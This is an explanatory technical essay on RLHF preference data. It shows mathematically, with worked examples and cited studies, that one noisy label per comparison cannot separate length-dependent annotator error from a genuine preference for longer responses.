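# Why noisy preference labels alone cannot separate feature-dependent annotator error from real preference

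## What do label noise and identifiability mean for preference data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between responses. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they think is better. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Annotators sometimes mark the wrong response, and how often they do so can vary with features of the responses, such as length. If annotators tend to choose longer responses, developers cannot tell from these choices alone whether people prefer longer responses or annotators choose them by mistake.

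*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates style with a prompt in which a user asks how to sleep better. One response is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other is several times as long, with headings, steps for tonight, a list of daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble lasts. Suppose an annotator picks the long one.

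The dataset records the same label whether the annotator prefers the longer answer or chose it by mistake. She may prefer it because it contains advice that the short one lacks, such as getting up for a while when sleep won't come, which a person who sleeps badly could reasonably want. Or she may have skimmed both answers and taken the headings and lists for thoroughness, but would have picked the short one had she read them properly.

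*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to grade legal writing, gives two explanations for why people might prefer longer answers. Good legal answers deal with edge cases and nuance, which takes space, but earlier studies have also documented a bias towards length in human rankings. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses were on average about 2.87 words longer than rejected ones, a small gap that either explanation could produce.

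### True labels, noisy labels and flip rates

The terms "true label" and "noisy label" come from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels. In preference data, the true label is the choice that developers want the reward model to learn, and nobody observes it. The noisy label is the choice an annotator recorded. It is called noisy because it can differ from the true label, though it may well match.

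Write x for a whole comparison, that is, the prompt and both responses, and order every pair so that the first response is the longer. Four quantities then describe what happens:

- p(x) is the probability that the true label favours the longer response.
- q(x) is the probability that the noisy label favours the longer response.
- e₊(x) is the flip rate when the true label favours the longer response: the chance that the annotator records the shorter.
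- e₋(x) is the flip rate when the true label favours the shorter response: the chance that the annotator records the longer.

A record in favour of the longer response can come about in two ways. Either the true label favours it and the annotator gets it right, or the true label favours the shorter response and the annotator gets it wrong. Adding the two gives

q(x) = (1 − e₊(x)) p(x) + e₋(x) (1 − p(x)).

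The flip rates can also be written as a table, the transition matrix T(x). *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines each entry as the probability that example x, with a given true label, receives a given noisy label. A comparison has only two possible labels, so the table has four cells. Each row adds up to one.

| | Annotator records the longer | Annotator records the shorter |
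|---|---|---|
| True label: longer | 1 − e₊(x) | e₊(x) |
| True label: shorter | e₋(x) | 1 − e₋(x) |

### Wrong by what standard?

Of these symbols, only q(x) has a value before someone decides what counts as the true label. The true label could be the choice the annotator would make after careful reading, the judgement of an expert (here perhaps a sleep physician), or the response that best fits a written guideline.

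In the sleep example, whether the annotator made an error depends on the standard. If the developer's guideline asks for brief answers, picking the long one is an error even if the annotator sincerely liked it. If the standard is her own considered judgement, it is an error only if a second, slower reading would change her mind. The physician might prefer the long answer for its extra advice, or the short one if some of that advice were unsound. Changing the standard changes p(x), e₊(x) and e₋(x), but not q(x).

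In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) ties the standard for a correct label to the annotators' role. If annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, a label is wrong when the designers would disagree with it. If they provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, that fact or those views set the standard. If they have authority to decide as representatives of the public, their considered choice is the standard, and little counts as error beyond slips.

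Coyne finds the first two roles in influential papers from 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with the researchers' own labels. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne also points out that instructions often leave annotators to guess which role they have, so one dataset may contain labels given under several standards. A single flip rate for such a dataset would be hard to interpret.

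Which votes count as errors depends on what is taken as the true label, as a medical dataset illustrates. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between answers and also score each answer on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. In 4.0% of the comparisons scored for harmlessness, the clinician chose the answer they had scored as more harmful. In 46.0%, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one. The difference between these figures means that 42% of pairs were tied on harmlessness, so that criterion alone gives them no true label. For one version of their ranking, the researchers flipped every vote that went against the clinician's own harmlessness or accuracy scores, which makes those scores the standard. If the clinician's overall preference were the standard instead, none of those votes would be errors.

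The preferred answers in that study were also longer, which Elhassan and colleagues call a verbosity bias. That name is fair if the standard is safety, but less obviously so if the standard is overall usefulness to a clinician, since the "surface" features that the researchers group with length include the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness.

Published noise rates warrant the same caution. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, which uses a model's predictions to flag suspect labels, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the examples in one and 47.77% in another. Nobody checked the flagged labels against a physician's judgment, a guideline or a second reading, so these percentages are not confirmed error rates.

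There may also be no true label to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators, like survey respondents, often answer without holding any view. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as answers with no underlying preference. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the proportion does not show how common such answers are. If an annotator has no preference in a comparison, p(x) has nothing to refer to when the standard is the annotator's own judgement, although an expert or a guideline could still supply a true label.

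### How flip rates vary

Once the standard is fixed, the flip rates can follow several patterns. The simplest is uniform noise, where e₊ and e₋ are equal and the same for every comparison. For example, an annotator produces uniform noise if they have the same one-in-twenty chance of misclicking on every pair.

Class-dependent noise has flip rates that depend only on the true label. For example, an annotation tool might preselect the longer response, and annotators might accept that choice without reading in one pair in ten. The flip rate is then e₋ = 0.1 when the true label favours the shorter response and e₊ = 0 when it favours the longer one. Because the pairs are ordered by length, this noise favours longer answers, but the flip rates are the same whether the responses differ by five words or five hundred.

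With feature-dependent noise, which the noisy-label literature calls instance-dependent noise, the flip rate varies from one comparison to the next. Annotators who skim might wrongly choose the longer response 2% of the time when the two are nearly equal in length and 30% of the time when one is a page longer. Pan and colleagues regard feature-dependent noise as the typical case for preferences, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. But according to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), most earlier methods for robust preference training assumed a fixed flip rate. The difference does not always matter in practice. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), training methods behaved much the same under feature-dependent and random flips when the features had a Gaussian distribution, but skewed features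 needed separate treatment.

Error is symmetric when e₊(x) = e₋(x), so that neither response benefits, and directional when the two differ. Uniform noise is symmetric by definition, but feature-dependent noise can be either. If annotators tire and guess more often on long pairs, both flip rates rise equally and the error stays symmetric. Xu and colleagues model symmetric feature-dependent error. Their flip rate depends on the average length of the two responses and the size of the gap between them, but not on which response is longer, so it cannot represent a mistaken preference for longer responses.

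Direction matters because of what each kind does to q(x). With a common flip rate e, the formula above becomes

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2e) (p(x) − ½).

Symmetric error below one half therefore moves q(x) towards an even split, but the response that the true labels favour still wins most of the recorded votes. Directional error can reverse the majority. If the true label favours the longer response 40% of the time, and annotators wrongly choose the longer response in 30% of the other cases but make no other mistakes, then q = 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The longer response wins most of the recorded votes even though the true labels favour the shorter one.

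### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models need a rule that turns scores into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a reward r and sets the probability of preferring A to B at

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

As Lambert notes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. If the difference is 0, each response is equally likely to be preferred. The response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance of being preferred if the difference is 1, and about 95% if it is 3. If the model holds for the true labels, then p(x) = σ(r(longer) − r(shorter)).

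To train a reward model, developers minimise a loss averaged over the dataset. For one comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small when the chosen response is already well ahead and large when it is behind. "Chosen" here can only mean the response in the noisy label, since the dataset holds nothing else. Suppose annotators record the longer response with probability q, and let d be the reward of the longer minus that of the shorter. The expected loss is then −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − q, which is zero exactly when σ(d) = q. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data therefore learns q(x). That is the right answer when nobody errs, because q(x) and p(x) then coincide; when annotators do err, their errors go into the rewards, which is how a mistake about length can turn into a reward for length.

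### Random choice and flips

In the Bradley–Terry model, the true label is itself random. When two responses differ in reward by only 0.2, the true label favours the slightly worse one about 45% of the time. This variation is part of p(x) and doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. A flip happens separately, after the true label is drawn, when the recorded label differs from it.

Simulations show the two steps clearly. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains reward models on simulated users' judgements of an agent's behaviour. It first draws each choice with a probability given by the logistic function of the scaled difference in value, then flips each resulting label independently with a fixed probability. Xu and colleagues use the same two steps in a training method for language models. They treat the Bradley–Terry choice as reflecting the annotator's real intention and attribute the flips to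 outside causes such as distraction or deliberate tampering.

We can't observe human annotators' preferences separately from their errors in reporting them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response as before 68.0% of the time. If every comparison were alike and each answer an independent draw, a 0.8 probability of choosing one particular response would produce that figure, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But 0.8 could reflect a true preference of 80% with no flips, or a practically certain preference that people misreport one time in five. Choices marked only "slightly better" were less consistent, as the model predicts for near-ties. Carelessness would probably also make those choices less consistent, since a small difference is easy to miss.

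Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, which developers can defensibly train on. They object that models of random choice do not separate this case from one in which the annotator's choices vary with features the reward model should not learn, such as the order in which the responses appear.

### Identifiability

Suppose a porter always weighs a suitcase and a rucksack together, on a scale with a jittery needle. One reading is 29.6 kg and the next is 30.5 kg. After averaging a thousand readings, he knows that the total is very close to 30 kg, but not whether the suitcase weighs 20 kg and the rucksack 10 kg, or the suitcase 12 kg and the rucksack 18 kg. More readings would reduce the error caused by the jitter, but the individual weights would remain unidentifiable until he made a new kind of observation, such as weighing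 the suitcase by itself.

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) defines a quantity as identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of the observed data. If two values produce the same distribution, no amount of data from that distribution can distinguish them.

For a single comparison with one noisy label per annotator, the true preference rate p(x) and the error rates e₊(x) and e₋(x) are unknown, and we can estimate only the recorded rate q(x) from the data. Suppose 70% of annotators record the longer response. With a thousand annotators, the standard error on that figure is about 1.4 percentage points, and with a million it is negligible. It could be that 70% truly favour the longer response and nobody errs. It could also be that opinion is evenly split, those who favour the longer response make no errors, and those who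 favour the shorter one record the longer one 40% of the time, which gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. More labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between these cases. Yao and colleagues make the general point that the transition matrix is not identifiable without further assumptions, which are themselves hard to verify from noisy labels.

Under Liu and colleagues' formal definition, a transition matrix counts as identified even if the names of the true labels could be swapped. This allowance matters more for preferences than for most classification problems. Here a swap replaces p(x) with 1 − p(x), so people who like long answers and mostly report it correctly become people who like short answers and mostly report it wrongly. Requiring e₊(x) + e₋(x) < 1 rules out the second interpretation. When the sum is exactly 1, q(x) equals e₋(x) whatever people prefer,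 so the labels contain no information about p(x).

When a dataset has only one label per comparison, analysts cannot observe even q(x) directly and have to estimate it by fitting a model across similar comparisons. More data improves this estimate, but the identifiability problem remains when q(x) is known exactly.

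## Why can one noisy label per example not reveal the error rate?

Suppose developers knew q(x) exactly for every comparison. To work back from it to people's preferences, they would have to solve

q(x) = (1 − e₊(x)) p(x) + e₋(x) (1 − p(x))

for p(x) without knowing either flip rate. Each comparison supplies one known number and three unknown ones. Adding comparisons doesn't improve the ratio, because every new x brings three new unknowns with it.

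### One equation, three unknowns

Having more unknowns than equations doesn't quite settle the matter. All four quantities are probabilities, and the limits of 0 and 1 could in principle leave only one solution. This does happen at the extremes: if every label favours the longer response, and e₊ + e₋ < 1, then p must be 1. Anywhere between the extremes, though, every value of p remains possible. Pick any p from 0 to 1, and flip rates that reproduce q are easy to find:

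- If p is above q, let annotators err only when the true label favours the longer response, with e₊ = 1 − q/p and e₋ = 0.
- If p is below q, let them err only when it favours the shorter one, with e₋ = (q − p)/(1 − p) and e₊ = 0.
- If p equals q, let them make no errors at all.

Putting these values into the formula gives back q each time. They also keep e₊ + e₋ below 1, so that requirement, which rules out swapping the names of the true labels, doesn't narrow the choice. Since we can choose p separately for each comparison, any function p(x) fits the labels. The same labels fit a population whose preference for longer answers grows with the gap in length, one whose preference shrinks, and one that doesn't care about length.

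Annotators who never erred (the case p = q) could have produced any set of single labels, so the labels alone can't show that anyone made a mistake.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two accounts that both give q = 0.7. The first two rows below show these accounts, and the next two show others that fit equally well.

| p | e₊ | e₋ | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
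| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 30% |

In the first row, everyone truly prefers the longer response, and annotators get it wrong three times in ten. The value of e₋ has no effect here because no true label favours the shorter response. In the second row, about 7% of the labels flip from longer to shorter and about 7% flip the other way, so the recorded share matches the true share even though one label in seven is wrong. In the last row, most people prefer the shorter response.

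*MIND* (2026), which proposes modeling errors through a few hidden types, describes this lack of identifiability as a core challenge of feature-dependent noise. Some methods can get around this problem, for example by finding examples whose true label is certain, but each adds something that the labels do not contain.

### Why more data and a better fit don't help

Take n comparisons with the same q, each labelled once. The probability of a particular set of labels in which k favour the longer response is

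qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The preference rate and the flip rates enter this expression only through q. Two accounts with the same q therefore give every possible dataset exactly the same probability, and no statistical test can favour one over the other, however large n becomes. (Several labels that share one true label are a different kind of data, and Liu and colleagues prove that three independent ones can be enough.)

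A better model has the same limit. Even a perfect one would output 0.7 for every comparison in the table, which is correct in all four rows. Checking the model on held-out labels from the same annotators doesn't help either. A model that always picks the longer response will agree with 70% of those labels whichever row is true. It would agree with the true labels 100% of the time in the first row, 70% in the second and third, and 40% in the last.

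Assuming that the flip rates depend only on the true label is not enough to identify them. A million comparisons then share the same two flip rates, which leaves far fewer unknowns, but *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that the rates are still unidentifiable without assumptions about how the features are distributed.

Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove a stronger result in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*. In their setting, the learner already knows π, the overall share of true labels that favour the longer response, and needs to find only the best classifier, here the rule that picks the response more likely to be truly better. Even with constant flip rates whose sum is below 1, the noisy labels determine this classifier only if π is exactly one half.

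It is easy to see why one half is special. With constant flip rates, p(x) is above ½ exactly when

q(x) > (1 − e₊ + e₋)/2.

Developers don't know the threshold on the right-hand side. But the average of q(x) over the whole dataset is (1 − e₊)π + e₋(1 − π), which equals the threshold when π = ½. In that case, they can compare each q(x) with the average without working out the flip rates.

For any other π, the average differs from the threshold. If π = 0.4 and q(x) averages 0.5, the flip rates could be e₊ = 0 and e₋ = 0.167, or e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.367. For a comparison with q = 0.55, the first pair gives p = 0.46 and the second gives p = 0.55, so which response is better depends on which pair is correct.

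Bakshi and Maity also ran a small simulation with two overlapping clusters of points. When the true labels were balanced, a method that weights each label by the frequency of the opposite one matched a classifier trained on the true labels. When only 35% of the true labels fell in one class, a gap between the two remained even with large samples. They add that nobody can check the balance from noisy labels. This is a serious obstacle for length, because assuming π = ½ means assuming that people truly prefer the longer response exactly half the time, and how often they do is part of what developers want to find out.

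### What the labels do determine

The labels do rule out some combinations. If q = 0.7, it can't be true both that everyone prefers the longer response and that annotators miss this only one time in ten. If developers knew both flip rates, they could rearrange the formula to get

p = (q − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋).

Usually they will know less than that, but they might be willing to say that neither flip rate exceeds some cap m, which limits p to a range.

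For a given p, the recorded share q is as high as possible when annotators never miss a true preference for the longer response and wrongly record the longer one as often as the cap allows. That gives q ≤ p + m(1 − p). It is as low as possible when all the errors go the other way, which gives q ≥ (1 − m)p. Solving both for p,

(q − m)/(1 − m) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − m),

where a lower end below 0 becomes 0 and an upper end above 1 becomes 1. The range can't be made any tighter from q and m alone, because every p inside it corresponds to some permitted pair of flip rates.

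Here is what the formula gives for a comparison in which 69% of labels favour the longer response.

| Cap m on both flip rates | Lowest possible p | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.767 |
| 0.3 | 0.557 | 0.986 |
| 0.4 | 0.483 | 1 |

With a cap of 0.3, most people must truly prefer the longer response, though the majority could be slim or nearly unanimous. With a cap of 0.4, the majority could prefer either response. The lowest possible true share is above ½ only if the recorded share q exceeds (1 + m)/2, where m is the cap. This threshold is 0.65 for the first cap and 0.70 for the second, so a recorded share of 0.69 is just below the second threshold.

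*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proves this threshold with a separate cap for each flip rate. To conclude that the longer response is better, one needs a cap only on e₋, the rate at which annotators wrongly choose it. The matching threshold for the shorter response, q < (1 − m)/2, needs a cap only on e₊. A developer who worries that length impresses annotators therefore has to justify only the cap on e₋ when the recorded majority favours the longer response.

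Cheng and colleagues build a training set by keeping each example that passes one of the thresholds and giving it the label that threshold guarantees, which may differ from the recorded label. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) collects examples the same way with a single cap.

Neither threshold covers the examples in between, which for m = 0.3 are the comparisons with a recorded share from 0.35 to 0.65. Cheng and colleagues show that training only on examples outside this band does not reliably lead to the best classifier, however many there are, because a whole region of the data is missing. They have people relabel a random sample from the band and assume the new labels are right. In preference data, the band could contain many comparisons, since close calls between two decent answers are common.

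The cap also has to come from outside the labels, because labels that fit an account with no errors can't show how large the errors might be. An average error rate isn't enough either. If a careful audit found that 10% of labels in a dataset were wrong, m could still be far above 0.1 for some comparisons, because the mistakes might be concentrated on the pairs with the largest gap in length.

### Why training often works anyway

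People routinely train classifiers on faulty labels, often without modeling the faults, and many of those classifiers work well. This seems to conflict with the claim that the labels don't reveal the error rate.

The answer is that a classifier needs much less than p(x). It only has to know which side of one half p(x) is on. In the oldest version of the problem, every label flips with the same probability e, and the true label is a fixed function of the example. A classifier that gets a share R of the true labels wrong will then disagree with the noisy ones at a rate of

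e + (1 − 2e)R.

With e = 0.2, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the noisy labels, and one with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The noise makes both classifiers look worse, but the more accurate one still disagrees with fewer labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason that ordinary training still works under such noise.

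He also shows how to estimate an upper bound on the noise rate from data in this setting. This is consistent with the proof above because the setting supplies the missing information that each true label is fixed. A perfect classifier then disagrees with the noisy labels at exactly the rate e, so any disagreement the best classifier can't remove must be noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some of the remaining disagreement is real variation in preference, and we can't tell from the labels how much.

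*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends the positive result to flip rates that vary from example to example. The error must be symmetric and below one half, but the true labels can be random. Such error never reverses the majority label for an example, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. The paper also proves that any method that approaches the best possible error rate on noisy labels does so on true labels. If the flip rate never exceeds ρ, a classifier's excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess on noisy labels. For ρ = 0.4 that factor is 5, so a classifier whose error rate is one percentage point above the best possible on noisy labels could be five points above the best possible on true ones.

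The result assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 theorem by Long and Servedio, in which a linear model trained with a standard convex loss under symmetric noise can end up little better than guessing. A suitable model can work well in practice. In a 2016 experiment, Menon and colleagues flipped about 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart. Isotron, a method that learns a direction in the data and a curve that turns positions along it into probabilities, still classified 95.65% of the test digits correctly. However, they had first removed the digits closest to the boundary, which made the task easier.

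### Which response is better, but not by how much

Knowing that the error is symmetric and below one half is enough for a classifier, which only has to predict which response is better, but not for a reward model, which has to output a score. In the earlier comparison with q = 0.69, this knowledge implies that the longer response is better, but the flip rate could still be anything from 0 to 0.31, and p anything from 0.69 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the longer response's lead in reward is therefore at least 0.80, with no upper limit.

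Menon and colleagues show that one half is the only threshold that survives. For any other threshold t, p(x) > t exactly when

q(x) > t + e(x)(1 − 2t),

and checking that requires the flip rate. A developer who wanted to keep only the comparisons in which at least 80% of people truly prefer the winner couldn't pick them out from q(x) alone.

Annotator error can also reverse which of two pairs appears to have the stronger preference. Suppose 90% of people truly prefer the longer response in one pair, but the pair is tiring to read, so annotators record the wrong choice 40% of the time, whichever response they prefer. The recorded share preferring the longer response is 0.58. In an easier pair, 70% prefer the longer response and annotators make no errors, so the recorded share is 0.70. A reward model fitted to these labels gives the longer response a larger reward margin in the second pair,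 though the true preference is stronger in the first.

Boundary-consistent noise, as Menon and colleagues call it, preserves the order. Roughly, errors must be most common where the true preference is closest to even and become rarer as it grows stronger, and e₊ − e₋ must not rise as p rises. This reasonably describes annotators who struggle with hard choices. It fits less well if errors depend on length, because two answers can differ greatly in both length and quality.

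### Directional error breaks the rescue

Directional error can reverse the majority, as in the earlier example of annotators who wrongly chose the longer response 30% of the time and made no other errors. In general, the recorded majority favours the longer response whenever

p > (½ − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋).

The right-hand side is ½ when e₊ = e₋, but drops to about 0.29 in the example. So whenever between 29% and 50% of people truly prefer the longer response, the label is more likely to favor it, even though most people prefer the shorter one. A model that learns q(x) perfectly also learns these errors.

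*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that a method using only noisy labels cannot, in general, avoid excess error. The two flip rates may vary freely, provided their sum never exceeds a number ρ below 1. In the worst case, any such method has an expected excess error of at least ρ/16, no matter how many labels it has. This holds even if the true labels of some examples are certain and few of the others have close to even odds between the two labels.

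Their proof constructs two cases that have opposite answers but produce the same data. In a version about response length with ρ = 0.4, the first case has 62.5% of people truly preferring the longer response in some group of comparisons, and annotators mislabel one in five of those preferences. In the second, only 37.5% prefer the longer response, and annotators mislabel one in five of the preferences for the shorter one. The share of labels favoring the longer response is one half in both cases (0.8 × 0.625 in the first, and 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 in the second). The rest of the data is also identical, so no method can do better than guess for this group.

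Im and Grigas also prove that ordinary training has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Since both bounds are proportional to ρ, they conclude that ordinary training is optimal and that correction methods are unnecessary unless one adds assumptions. But the bounds are far apart. At ρ = 0.1 they are 0.6 and 30 percentage points, and at ρ = ⅓ the upper bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A correction method could still be much better than ordinary training without violating either bound.

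Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, get much closer bounds by looking at each example separately. They define its relative signal strength, which for two labels is

(q − ½)/(p − ½),

or 0 if that ratio is negative. With symmetric error it is simply 1 − 2e. It is 0 wherever the recorded majority and the true majority disagree. Let ε be the share of examples whose signal strength is no higher than some chosen level. Ordinary training on the noisy labels then has an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data, as long as the model can represent the best classifier for the noisy labels. No method can guarantee less than about ε/2 over all problems of this kind. The paper's subtitle is "Ignorance Is Bliss", but that needs reading with care. Ignoring the noise is close to the best that anyone can guarantee from these labels, and if ε is large the best is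 still bad.

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gave general conditions under which the noisy and true labels agree on the best answer. Zhu and colleagues also show that symmetric error below one half is necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee this agreement whatever the true preferences are. Even a slight directional error reverses the majority for some p close enough to one half. If every true label is certain, the two flip rates can differ as long as both are below one half.

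That second case probably explains much of the practical success. Zhu and colleagues tested their approach on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that human annotators labelled with ten categories. In its noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier, trained on image features with no allowance for noise, still reached 95.71% accuracy, against 96.34% for the best specialised method. It beat the specialised methods on the other four versions and on a related set with a hundred categories. They conjecture that the most common label for an image is wrong for at most about 4% of the images.

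Labelling errors are easier to identify in photographs, because almost everyone who looks carefully agrees on whether a picture shows a truck or a frog. People often disagree about which of two competent answers is better, and an annotator's slight bias towards longer answers matters most when the true split is close to even.

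## Why does a length-dependent error look like a length preference in a reward model?

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to score 4,000 responses from a language model. Longer responses tended to score higher. The researchers called this a length bias, on the grounds that length alone shouldn't determine how helpful or harmless an answer is. But the scores would look the same if people really wanted longer answers, because in the Bradley–Terry model a bias towards length and a real preference for it add the same amount to a response's score.

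### One sum, two explanations

Take a pair of responses and let d be the quality gap, which is the true reward of the longer response minus that of the shorter, leaving out any reward for length itself. The Bradley–Terry model is simplest in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing the longer response divided by the chance of choosing the shorter. If nobody cares about length and nobody errs, then

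log(q / (1 − q)) = d.

Now suppose annotators are biased towards length and choose as if the longer response's reward were c higher than it is. The log-odds become d + c. Suppose instead that annotators report their preferences perfectly, and that people value length enough to raise the longer response's true reward by c. The log-odds are again d + c.

Both explanations, and any mixture of them, therefore give every comparison the same probability. If length truly adds t to the reward and annotator error adds c − t, the two contributions still sum to c. t can even be negative. When c = 0.8, length might truly lower the reward by 0.5 while annotator error favours it by 1.3.

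In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove this for any attribute that a computer can read off a response, such as Markdown formatting or the name in a signature. In their model, each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of every response with the attribute. Their Corollary 4 concerns the average of these biases, the part all annotators share. If we subtract any number c from every annotator's bias and add c to the reward of every response with the attribute, the probability of every judgement stays the same. We can therefore learn from the votes how annotators' biases differ, but not what their average is.

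The proof is by substitution. If only one response in a pair has the attribute, its reward rises by c and the annotator's bias towards that response falls by c, so their sum is unchanged. If both responses have the attribute or neither does, any changes cancel within the pair.

Ferrara and colleagues also show that the training loss is convex in the rewards and biases together, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The best solutions form a line, and every point on it fits the data equally well. A better optimiser would reach the line sooner, but the loss would not guide it to the true point.

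Carefully matched pairs don't separate error from preference either. In one example, an annotator compares two copies of the same answer, one signed Emily Miller and the other Greg Miller. Even though the copies are equal in quality, we can infer only the sum of the real reward for the name and the annotator's bias towards it from the choices.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, reach the same conclusion for language models that judge other models' answers. They fixed the bias at different values and refitted the quality scores each time. On 48 sets of real judgements, the best achievable fit was the same to four decimal places whatever the bias, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. They note that the underlying mathematics is old and already familiar to psychometricians.

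Software that fits quality and bias together will still give an estimate of each. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that the split between the two comes from the prior, the analyst's assumption, made before fitting, about likely values. Their prior treats true quality as unrelated to the attribute, so any part of a response's apparent quality that rises with the attribute counts mostly as bias, even if it is real quality.

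A reward model scores each response separately, so it can match the annotators' tilt exactly only if the tilt is proportional to the difference in some measure of each response, such as its word count. Suppose annotators instead tilt by 0.8 towards whichever response is longer, however small the difference. Take three equally good responses of 100, 200 and 300 words. To match the comparisons between neighbours, the reward must rise by 0.8 at each step, which predicts a tilt of 1.6 between the shortest and the longest, but the annotators' tilt for that pair is only 0.8.

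This mismatch appears only if the same responses occur in several comparisons. Even then, it would show that no Bradley–Terry reward fits the labels, which could also happen because people's real preferences don't follow the model. Ferrara and colleagues note the same limit for their length attribute. They count a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the response it is compared with, and a reward can represent that only through a proxy such as the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

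### Two worlds with the same labels

We can translate the tilt into flip rates by comparing two imaginary worlds. In World A, annotators make no errors, and people value length enough to add 0.8 to the reward of the longer response. In World B, people do not value length. Annotators who truly favour the longer response always record it, so e₊ = 0, but those who favour the shorter one sometimes record the longer one instead.

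| Quality gap d | Recorded share q, both worlds | True share p, World A | True share p, World B | e₋, World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.269 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.731 | 0.47 |

In the middle row, the two responses are equally good apart from length. In World A, the log-odds of choosing the longer response are 0.8, which gives a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.690. In World B, true preferences are evenly split, but 38% of those who prefer the shorter response record the longer one, which gives 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.69. All the labels are correct in World A, while between 13% and 19% are wrong in World B, depending on the row.

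The flip rates in the last column follow a simple rule. When e₊ = 0, e₋ is (q − p)/(1 − p), as before. Putting in p = σ(d) and q = σ(d + c) reduces this to

e₋ = (1 − e^(−c)) q.

With c = 0.8, the factor in brackets is about 0.55. The flip rate rises with q, so annotators switch to the longer response more often the better it is relative to the shorter one. They seldom switch when it is plainly worse; at a quality gap of −3, they would switch about 5.5% of the time. Real people might well behave like this, since padding is less likely to impress a reader when the answer is bad.

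World B matches World A exactly only if the flip rate follows this rule. If e₋ were instead 0.38 at every quality gap, the recorded shares in the three rows would be 0.547, 0.690 and 0.833, which correspond to length bonuses of 1.19, 0.80 and 0.61. No single length bonus produces all three shares. A developer who could see the quality gaps would notice the difference, but the gaps are part of what the reward model has to learn. A recorded share of 0.547 could come from a gap of −1 and a bonus of 1.19, or from a gap of −0.61 and a bonus of 0.8.

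Human comparisons contain tilts of about this size. Ferrara and colleagues examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of responses. Excluding ties, the longer response won 73% of the judgements (log-odds of 0.99) when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. If the responses in every such pair were otherwise equally good, people might value the extra length at 0.99 in log-odds. Or they might not value it at all, so that their preferences split evenly, and annotators who favoured the shorter response might have recorded the longer one by mistake 46% of the time.

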